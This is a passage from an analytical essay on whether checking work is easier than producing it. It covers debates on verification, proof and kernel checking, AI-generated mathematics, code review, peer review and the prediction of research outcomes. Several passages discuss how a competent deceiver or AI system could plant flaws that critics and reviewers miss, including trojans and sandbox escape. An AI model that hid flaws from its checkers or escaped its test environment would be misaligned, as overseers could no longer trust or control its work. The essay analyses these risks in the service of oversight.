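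Christiano accepts this but says that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work. That is reasonable when the penalty is large. If a fraudster gains £10,000 by succeeding and loses £100,000 by getting caught, fraud loses money on average once the chance of getting caught is above one in 11. But this calculation assumes that the fraudster fears the penalty and that the victim can survive the frauds that succeed, so a low detection rate is much less reassuring when a single success would be a disaster.

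### The argument over halting programs

Wentworth and Christiano debated how much these difficulties matter in 2022, in the comments under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth had offered the halting program as an example of something trivial to generate but impossible to verify.

The example is sound, but the two tasks aren't equally demanding. The maker can choose any halting program, while the checker has to handle every possible program. One commenter says that an even comparison would require the maker to generate all the programs that halt, which is also impossible. The example shows that making one good thing can be easier than judging an arbitrary thing, but not that the maker's simple program is hard to check.

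Christiano replied that the same is true of a pile of sand. If he were asked for a pile more than six inches tall, he could make one that was 12 inches. If somebody gave him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments to check it, and he would also have to decide what "tall" means for a heap of loose grains. But a person who wants a tall pile can avoid these problems by asking for a taller one.

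Christiano treats programs the same way. Suppose he asks for a program that halts, and somebody sends one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The program halts only if those axioms are inconsistent. He wouldn't try to find out whether they are, and would tell the sender to try again.

Sending back borderline work and asking for something obviously better works when asking again takes little effort and a good maker can easily exceed the standard, as with sand. It works less well when even the best candidates are borderline. A doctor choosing between two treatments with nearly equal survival rates can't reject both and ask for an obviously better one. Christiano grants that there are plenty of cases where checking isn't easier, though he is less sure that they matter.

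Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the problem. The checker has to be right about every input, and an adversary will look for the inputs that fool him. Sending back confusing work doesn't protect him from work that looks clear but is wrong. This is Wentworth's strongest point, because the strategy relies on the checker noticing when he is unsure, and a competent deceiver will make sure he has no doubts about the work.

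Christiano responded that the checker doesn't have to find the flaw himself. Telling whether a program has a security hole is extremely hard, but confirming a correct claim that it has one is in practice quite easy. Leike says the same about bugs in general, especially if someone points to the line and supplies an input that triggers the bug. A *critic*, which can be a person or a system, could therefore search for specific flaws and point them out for a judge to confirm or dismiss. Christiano expects people to use AI systems as critics of other AI systems' work.

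This is mostly right about software, though another commenter mentions bugs that he understood exactly and still couldn't reproduce reliably. He also raises a more serious objection. Suppose an AI system points out a flaw, the programmers fix it, and they repeat this until the system finds nothing more. Although each flaw was easy to confirm, they still don't know that the program is safe, because confirming that no flaws remain is as hard as ever.

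When a critic reports no flaws, how confident we can be that there are none depends on how many it tends to miss. Suppose a program has ten flaws and a critic has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Adding a second, equally good critic that misses flaws independently of the first raises the chance that they find all ten between them to about 90%. But someone who plants a flaw will try to choose one that both critics miss.

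Christiano then said that it would be more interesting to see a real vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that if such cases existed, he would usually expect not to notice them, and that he would have trouble confirming one even if someone showed it to him. He therefore thinks the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare.

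His argument works well for flaws that nobody has found. If reviewers miss most of the holes in a program, they won't know they missed them. The argument is weaker against Christiano's claim, which is about flaws that somebody has found and explained. Christiano points out that flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm, so people can look for ones that take an hour, ten hours, or a hundred. If flaws that nobody can confirm were common, there should also be many that an expert can confirm only after a week of work, and those would leave a record.

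People can also create examples on purpose. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks innocent but secretly does something harmful. Whoever wrote an entry knows where the trick is, so they can explain it to other people and measure how long they take to see it. Christiano looked at some of the results and reports that laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly when someone points them out. This is useful evidence, although he doesn't report timing anyone, and programs written for a contest are much easier to explain than a large commercial system. He also says his question is whether a slightly superhuman AI system could find harder examples, which a contest between people can't settle.

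Wentworth's other evidence was juries, which he calls wildly unreliable. He infers that one lawyer must sometimes point out a real problem in the other's case that the jurors cannot confirm. A commenter suggests that the court may instead have failed to explain clearly what the jurors had to decide, or that they may have understood but decided on some other basis. The commenter also points out that Wentworth's explanation requires verdicts to be unreliable given what the lawyers told the jury, not only given what really happened. The commenter doubts that juries' bad reputation comes from comparing verdicts with what the lawyers said.

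## What checking finished work costs in mathematics, software and research

Wentworth and Christiano argued mostly from invented cases. For some real work, people have recorded how much effort went into producing it and checking it. Dividing the first by the second gives about 10^17 for factoring a certain 250-digit number, and about a tenth for the core of one operating system, where checking meant proving that it meets its specification. A ratio means little unless we also know what errors the checking missed, and those are usually harder to find out than the hours spent.

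### Factoring a 250-digit number

RSA-250 is a 250-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges. *Factorization of RSA-250* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reported that finding its two prime factors took roughly 2,700 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years.

To check the answer, a computer multiplies the two 125-digit factors. Each fills seven of the 64-bit blocks a processor works with, so the check takes 49 small multiplications and some additions, which a modern processor finishes in well under a microsecond. The 2,700 years of computing that found the factors is about 85 billion seconds, at least 85 quadrillion (roughly 10^17) times as long as the check. A reader with a pencil can make a partial check in a minute. The factors end in 367 and 711, whose product is 260,937, and its last three digits match those of RSA-250. A random wrong pair would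 pass this test at most about once in 400 tries.

Multiplying the two factors doesn't show that they are prime. Cook mentions *Pratt certificates*, which let a reader quickly confirm that a large number is prime. The certificate for 7 uses the number 3. Dividing 3^6 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3^3 and 3^2 leave 6 and 2, and this combination is possible only if 7 is prime. The exponents are 6, which is one less than 7, and 6 divided by each of its prime factors, so making such a certificate for a large prime requires factoring the number just below it. Boudot and colleagues printed those factors too.

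Factoring has become cheaper since. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260 in September 2026, using about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time at an estimated cost of $414,000. Lu cut the cost of the longest stage about tenfold compared with earlier public work. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer factored the larger RSA-896 the same month with about 30 processor-years. A tenfold saving in factoring reduces the ratio of factoring cost to checking cost from about 10^17 to about 10^16.

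### Proofs that people have to read

A computer can't check most mathematical proofs with a simple calculation, so somebody has to read them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap.

Kempe used the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set that country aside, coloured the rest, and put it back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours, such as red and green, throughout a connected patch of countries with those colours. The swap is safe because every country bordering the patch is blue or yellow. For a country with five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Each is safe alone, but the first can change the patch that the second depends on, which may leave two neighbouring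 countries the same colour. Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which this happens.

Anyone with Heawood's map and some coloured pencils can carry out both swaps and see the clash. The fatal flaw still survived for eleven years in a short, much-discussed argument, though the delay doesn't measure the work of finding it, because nobody knows how many people read the proof closely in that time. Heawood also used the sound part of the proof to show that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour claim in 1976 with the help of a long computer calculation.

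Thomas Hales finished his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, after about six years of work, part of it with his student Samuel Ferguson. The conjecture, which dates from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales submitted some 250 pages of argument and about three gigabytes of programs and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which appointed twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they couldn't certify all of it and had no energy left to keep trying.

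If each referee spent half a day a week on the proof for those four years, together they spent about five person-years. That is a guess, but it would mean that checking the proof took roughly as much work as writing it, and the referees still did not reach a full verdict.

In 2003 Hales began Flyspeck, a project to remove the remaining doubt by writing out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check step by step. He expected it to take about 20 person-years. More than 20 people contributed before it ended in 2014, and they repaired mistakes in the original text, none of which overturned the theorem. Checking the proof this way almost certainly took more labour than producing it.

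Nearly all of that labour went into writing the formal proof. Once it existed, a computer could recheck it repeatedly without a geometer's help. A sceptic now has to confirm only that the final statement matches what Kepler meant and that the checking program is sound. Because the first check of Hales's proof took so much work and each later one takes little, whether formalising it was worthwhile depends partly on how many people need to be sure.

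### A kernel whose proof took longer than its code

The developers of seL4 produced a computer-checked proof for software, as Flyspeck did for geometry. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do, and consists of about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing it took a little over two person-years, while proving that the code does what its specification requires took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself. The ratio of development effort to proof effort is therefore about 0.1, or 0.2 without the tools.

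Testing, which took less work than the proof, had found 16 defects in the C code. The attempt to prove the code correct found and removed 144 more. Errors could still remain in what the proof assumed to be correct, including the hardware, the C compiler, and the specification.

Going from code that mostly works to code that provably meets its specification took between five and ten times as much labour as writing the code. This doesn't show that checking a kernel is ten times harder than writing one, because the kernel written in two person-years had at least 160 defects. Anyone who had to write a kernel and be sure it had no defects would also have needed something like the proof, just as the salesman's colleague would have had to rule out every shorter route. Klein and his colleagues expected a second kernel to need about six person-years of proof, which is still more than the code needed.

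### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased AI model, on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the computation cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. This is probably too low, because OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each failure cost as much as a success, each result cost nearly 11 times as much, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

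Suppose an expert who earns $50 an hour needs a 40-hour week to check one result. The check then costs $2,000, about as much as the result may have cost to produce. Checking 372 results would take more than seven years of full-time expert work.

OpenAI did part of this work in advance. About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so. A proof that OpenAI announced in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, had already failed a similar comparison. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code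 contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different ones.

OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop that earlier proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Developing the proof therefore took about five times as long as formalising and verifying it, though the 17 hours don't include the weeks that mathematicians have since spent trying to follow the argument.

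Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some for faulty proofs and some for problems such as citations. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, and a company representative said that it had released about half of the results without full verification.

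Within a few days, people had found problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The share with errors could be much higher, since that figure leaves out any problems not yet found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the results that have no Lean proof. In late November, Infobae still reported that about 42% had one.

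Progress in checking proofs has been uneven since October. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still awaiting verification in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. The same article reports that an Anthropic mathematician used AI to obtain a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that researchers verified it within about a week of its announcement. Experts will presumably put other work aside to check a proof of the most famous problem in mathematics, but they can't do that 372 times.

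Some manuscripts may never get a proper reading. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found a manuscript so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. This is Christiano's policy of sending back work that the checker can't follow. It saves checkers time, but if Sutherland is right that most of the results are sound or fixable, it would produce many false rejections.

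### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Software companies have the same problem with more routine work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they join the main code. By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

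Reviewers kept up by looking less closely. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had tripled, people were commenting on about 1.7 times as many pull requests, but about nine times as many were going through with no human review.

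He and colleagues don't report how many hours reviewers spent, so nobody can calculate a cost ratio from their data. They do report that one AI coding tool cost $856 per developer in April 2026, when the average developer submitted 44 pull requests. That is about $19 per pull request, not counting the developer's own time. For a reviewer who costs $80 an hour, about 15 minutes of work costs the same amount.

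It isn't clear what the company lost by reviewing less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed within two weeks by a bug fix than by a new feature. The human reviews may never have caught many bugs, or the automated ones may catch them just as well. It's also possible that the damage hasn't shown up yet. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain.

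### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike uses peer review to argue that research can be checked well in far less time than it takes to do. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, over 80 times as long as the 12 hours spent on four three-hour reviews. He says two committees reviewing the same paper agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it, which he calls incredibly high.

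The 77% comes from an experiment at the 2021 conference, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The organisers sent each of 882 papers to two separate committees, without telling either about the other. Both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 462, and they disagreed on 203. Authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing their first reviews, and the organisers counted those as agreement.

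Committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. The conference accepted about 26% of its submissions. Two committees that each accepted 26% at random would both accept 0.26 × 0.26, or 7%, and both reject 0.74 × 0.74, or 55%, so they would agree about 62% of the time. The usual correction, called *Cohen's kappa*, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

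(0.77 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.4

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.4 figure is slightly too high. The committees in the experiment accepted 22.7% of their papers on average, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 65% and lowers the score to about 0.35. Excluding withdrawn papers, on which the committees could not disagree, lowers it further to about 0.31.

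Leike's other figure is weaker. He says that committees agree 94% of the time about which papers deserve an oral or spotlight presentation, the conference's honours for its best papers. One set of committees chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Committees picking at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time, because nearly every paper is on neither list. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the improvement over chance at 8%.

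The most important result for authors is that, on average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. An earlier run of the experiment, in 2014, had a similar result. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the two committees in that run disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

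The reviews still contain information. In 2021 one committee accepted about 49% of the papers the other had accepted, but only 15% of those the other had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. Leike is right that 12 hours of reading gives a much better verdict than a coin toss, with around a hundredth of the work. That may be good enough for filling a conference programme, but it's poor for an author whose career depends on one paper.

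Longer reviews might not help much. In a survey for the same conference, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time, although they presumably knew the papers far better than any reviewer. This is partly because nobody has stated exactly what makes a paper good. Reviewers also notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals and found that two human reviewers' criticisms of the same paper overlapped by only 3.4%. With so little overlap, a third reviewer would probably find more faults.

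The rate of agreement doesn't measure whether the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both chose papers by the number of references, they would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Disagreement gives a minimum error rate. If every paper has a correct verdict, one committee was wrong on each of the 203 papers they disagreed about, so the average number of errors per committee was at least half of 203, or 11.5% of all the papers. Disagreement doesn't give a maximum, because both committees can make the same mistake.

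Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and the correlation among accepted papers is low partly because the reviewers had already removed the weakest. But a committee deciding which accepted papers to honour must choose from that same narrow range, where the scores barely predicted citations.

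### The costs side by side

The table includes the time spent writing a formal proof as part of checking, even though the proof only has to be written once. The ratios for factoring and peer review are both large, but peer review, unlike multiplying the factors, doesn't settle whether the work is correct. The ratio is blank where the records don't give the hours.

| Work | Producing | Checking | Ratio | Errors that remained |
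|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of RSA-250 | 2,700 core-years | Under a microsecond to multiply (estimate) | About 10^17 | None in the product |
| Kempe's four-colour proof | Unknown | Unknown | – | A fatal gap for eleven years |
| Kepler proof, refereeing | About six years, partly by two people | Twelve referees over about four years | – | Referees 99% certain; mistakes found later |
| Kepler proof, Flyspeck | As above | About 20 person-years expected; finished after 11 years | Probably below 1 | None known |
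| seL4 microkernel | Just over 2 person-years | 20 person-years, or 11 without reusable tools | 0.1 to 0.2 | None known against the specification, if its assumptions hold |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours | 17 hours to formalise and verify | About 5 | Lean proof differs from the paper |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, perhaps 11 times more with failures | Unknown and unfinished | – | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within days; over half of results without a Lean proof |
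| Code review at one company | About $19 of AI use per change, plus developers' time | Hours not recorded | – | No rise in reversals; other defects unknown |
| NeurIPS paper | Over 1,000 hours | About 12 hours | Over 80 | Second committee rejects half of accepted papers; at least 11.5% of verdicts wrong |

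## How well ideas can be judged before they are tried

A conference reviewer reads about finished experiments, while a committee deciding whether to fund the same experiments has only a proposal. Nobody knows yet whether the idea works, and the committee can't find out by reading the proposal more carefully. It can predict the outcome, or fund a small part of the trial to get early evidence.

### From reading to full trial

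Suppose a council wants to know whether a roundabout would shorten the queues at a crossroads. It has four options, each of which costs more than the one before and usually leaves less to guess. An engineer can read the proposal in an hour and give an opinion. She can simulate the traffic in a week, but the simulation contains only what she puts into it, and she may forget the drivers who will switch from other roads once the queues are shorter. The council can mark out a temporary roundabout with cones for a month, which tests it on real drivers but not in all seasons. Or it can build the roundabout and count cars for a year.

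In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can predict results for AI research agents, which are programs that propose, write and run machine-learning experiments. They took 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier runs and asked the models which of each pair would lead to the better result. Some models could only read the plans, the code and the scores of earlier programs, while others could also run small pilot experiments before answering.

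| What the judge did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessed | 50% |
| Read the plans and code (one model) | 65% to 67% |
| Read them (three models, with an arbiter weighing their reasons) | 69% |
| Ran pilots for up to 5 minutes | 79% |
| Ran pilots for up to 30 minutes | 83% |
| Ran pilots for up to 4 hours | 84% |

Five minutes of pilot runs cut the error rate from 31% to 21%, but allowing four hours cut it only to 16%. Even running both programs in full might not remove the remaining errors, because the correct choice was the program that led to the best score after later improvements, and a program that scores lower now may be easier to improve. Foster and colleagues left out pairs that were nearly tied, so the judges would probably do worse on pairs chosen at random.

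To fit the time limit, the pilots ran simplified versions of each program, for example with less data or shorter training. Pilots that used the full dataset predicted better than those that used a sample. Pilots predicted much worse when they dropped the program's learning-rate schedule or its data augmentation (training on altered copies of examples). Many of the programs needed these to work well, and a pilot can mislead if it leaves out something the idea depends on.

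Even a full trial can leave doubt, as the trial of the low-fat diet did about new cases of breast cancer.

### Reviewing code without running it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike asks whether code is easier to check than to write if the checker isn't allowed to run it. He is thinking of code from an AI system that might contain a trojan (a hidden harmful function) or break out of the sealed-off environment used to test risky programs. Running such code could cause the harm the reviewer is trying to prevent.

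Leike suggests, without settling the question, that rewriting an AI system's code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. This is plausible for a short program, because whoever rewrites it doesn't have to find the flaw. But rewriting a long program removes most of the benefit of having the AI system write it.

In the table, five minutes of pilots raised accuracy by about ten points, which gives some idea of what a reviewer loses by not running ordinary code. But this doesn't answer Leike's question, because the judges were choosing the better of two programs and nobody had hidden anything in either. Finding a trojan is harder, and running the code might not help much if the trojan activates only on a particular input.

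### Choosing between two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experts can predict which of two AI research ideas will work better. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The winner was the method that did better on most of the paper's standard tests. The test set, which people checked by hand, had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after June 2024.

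Wen and colleagues gave 45 of these pairs, all about language processing, to 25 researchers in that field. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority chose the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, while guessing would average 50%. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised the score to 60%, but that figure is inflated because those researchers were picked by their scores on the same pairs.

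The researchers barely agreed with one another either. On average, each one sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for each member of a group of five people tossing coins.

A language model did better than the experts after extra training on 6,000 older pairs of ideas with known winners. Using a program that searched for related papers, it chose correctly in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the result is probably not luck, but 45 pairs are too few to measure the system's lead over the experts precisely. The test was also harder for the system than for the experts, because the system had to give the same answer when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order.

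The system scored 77% on all 1,585 pairs, so the 45 pairs were harder than average, at least for it. The experts might have done better on a more typical sample.

Testing on published ideas can also make prediction look easier than it is. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one, so a judge could do well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. They also used a language model to suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a shortcut would have picked the winner and 69% when it would have picked the loser. The system may therefore have relied on some shortcuts, but they don't explain most of its success.

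The system was also tested on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method, and it was right about 21 of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system can judge unpublished ideas.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) ran a larger study in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards, which are public rankings of methods by their score on a given test. They too counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same winner in both orders. Guessing at random each time would give the right answer in both orders for 25% of pairs. A small language model scored 20% before training on these pairs and 77.1% afterwards. GPT-5, a much larger model without this training, scored 61.1%.

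The trained model did much worse on unfamiliar subjects. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, its score fell to 46%, and the best of several versions reached 49%. Some of the fall came from the new set including close contests, which are harder to judge and which Mule and colleagues had left out of the original set. GPT-5's score also fell, from 61% to 46%, although some of the older papers may have been in its training data, which would have helped it on the original set. The trained model lost about twice as many points as GPT-5, which suggests that much of what it had learned applied only to the kind of research it was trained on.

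### Ratings before and after the work

Published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, whether or not it looked promising. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the result. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other reviewers had given the written proposals.

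Before the ideas were tried, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the experts' ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more, but the difference between the final averages was small enough to be due to chance. Anyone choosing between the two groups by the first scores would have picked the AI's ideas, which turned out no better and perhaps worse.

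The scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. A judge's *predictive validity* is the correlation between their scores and how the ideas turn out, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The overall scores had a predictive validity of 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the AI's. The samples were too small to rule out a true correlation of about 0.3. The later scores were also reviewers' opinions, and disagreement among reviewers tends to lower the correlation.

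Part of the problem may be that reviewers weren't trying to predict whether an idea would work. One wrote of an AI-generated idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and said it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of working, and would deserve an 8 if it worked and a 3 if it didn't. Its expected score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3, or 4, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8. Asking reviewers to estimate the chance of success separately might help.

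The researchers also scaled back some of the AI's proposals. Six included having people rate a model's answers, sometimes native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. But even when Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores for the AI's ideas still fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas. After seeing the results, reviewers also noticed weaknesses they had overlooked in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

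### Predicting the next experiment

Prediction works better for small changes to a program that already runs. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five language models to predict how 269 such changes would affect scores on eight tasks from past competitions. The prompts included the existing program, its score, the proposed change and the new code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the changes, where a coin toss would get 50%. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes in score at 0.7. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.36.

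The 82% may overstate how well the model would do in ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues wanted a mix of good and bad outcomes, so they asked for half of the changes to be designed to make the score worse. Researchers normally propose only changes they expect to help, and a change meant to lower the score may be easier to recognise than one that lowers it by mistake.

Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large changes. When a change was two standard deviations from zero, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 standard deviations on average. But a forecaster who can't tell exactly which changes will be large should make cautious predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster with a correlation of 0.7 would predict about 1 on average in this case, so Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme by that standard.

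Accuracy depended heavily on the task. The correlation for Opus 5.5 was about 0.97 when the program identified abusive comments, but only about 0.62 when it identified dog breeds from photographs. All five models predicted the direction of large changes better than that of small changes, whose direction can depend on which examples happen to be in the test.

No forecaster can predict how a result will vary between repeats of the same experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated this variation by repeating 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each. They then had language models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in the same series. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61. Someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have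 an average error of at least 0.21. The best models' average error was about halfway between these two figures.

Experiments in the natural sciences seem harder to predict. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that language models correctly predicted between 14% and 26% of outcomes, and that experts in the relevant fields predicted about 20%. These figures can't be compared directly with scores for choosing between two ideas, because some questions had to be answered in the forecaster's own words. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, so a scientist couldn't safely rely even on their most confident predictions.

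### Economists and start-up mentors

The average of experts' predictions can sometimes be accurate even when most of the individual predictions are poor. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to forecast an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Different groups had different incentives, such as higher pay or a donation to charity. The academics learned how hard people had worked in three groups and forecast the other 15. Their average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

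Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. It can't remove a mistake they all share. Shared mistakes may be one reason the majority vote did so badly in the study by Wen and colleagues, though five people are also far fewer than 208. The economists also had other advantages, since they had three results to start from and researchers had spent decades studying how people respond to pay.

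As a group, the academics predicted the results more accurately than non-experts did, but they were no better at putting the 15 incentives in order. Academics with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate than other academics.

How well experts can predict a start-up's success seems to depend on the industry. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky, 2020) studied more than 500 young companies that had applied to a mentoring programme at MIT. Experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives read a short summary of each company, without meeting the founders, and said whether it interested them. Companies that attracted more interest were more likely to bring a product to market, but only in fields that depend heavily on research, such as medical devices and energy. In consumer products and software, the experts' interest predicted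 little.

A likely explanation is that a summary is enough for an engineer to judge whether a new battery is plausible, but not enough for anyone to judge whether people will want a new app. The mentors' interest may also have helped some companies succeed, which would make the mentors look like better forecasters than they were.

### What makes an outcome predictable

People and programs learn to predict by finding out whether they were right. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on the results of 6,000 earlier contests, which raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%. A weather forecaster gets similar feedback every day when she learns whether it rained. But a researcher who spends 103 hours on each idea can test fewer than 20 in a working year, and may never find out whether the ideas she rejected would have worked.

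Experience helps most when the new case resembles the old ones. The model that Mule and colleagues trained had seen other methods from many of the leaderboards in its main test, and it did much worse when the subject changed. This is a serious limitation when looking for unusual ideas, because the more original an idea is, the fewer similar cases a judge can compare it with.

A judge who has no similar case can still start from the base rate, the share of such ideas that work. For changes to websites, this share is low. Companies measure it with controlled experiments, showing a change to randomly chosen visitors and comparing them with the rest. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved their target measure, a third made no clear difference, and a third made things worse. At Google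 and at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, only about 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results.

Somebody at the company thought each of these ideas was worth building and testing, yet most of the changes didn't do what they were meant to do. The staff may still have had good judgement. If only one in 100 of all the ideas they considered would have helped, a success rate of 15% among those they tested would be impressive. Finding out how many of all the ideas would have helped would require testing a random sample of the ones they turned down, which companies rarely do.

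Occasionally somebody tests a neglected idea anyway. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a different way of displaying ad headlines on Bing. Managers gave the idea low priority, and nobody worked on it for more than six months. Then an engineer noticed that it would take little time to program, and ran an experiment. The change raised revenue by 12%, which was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

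## What an imperfect advance check is worth

The engineer at Bing didn't have to predict whether the new headlines would work, because testing them took little effort. When a full trial takes a lot of time or money, a prediction can be worth making even if it is often wrong. Its value depends on how much time and money it takes to produce and test ideas, how many of the ideas are good, and which mistakes the judge makes.

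### The cost of finding one good idea

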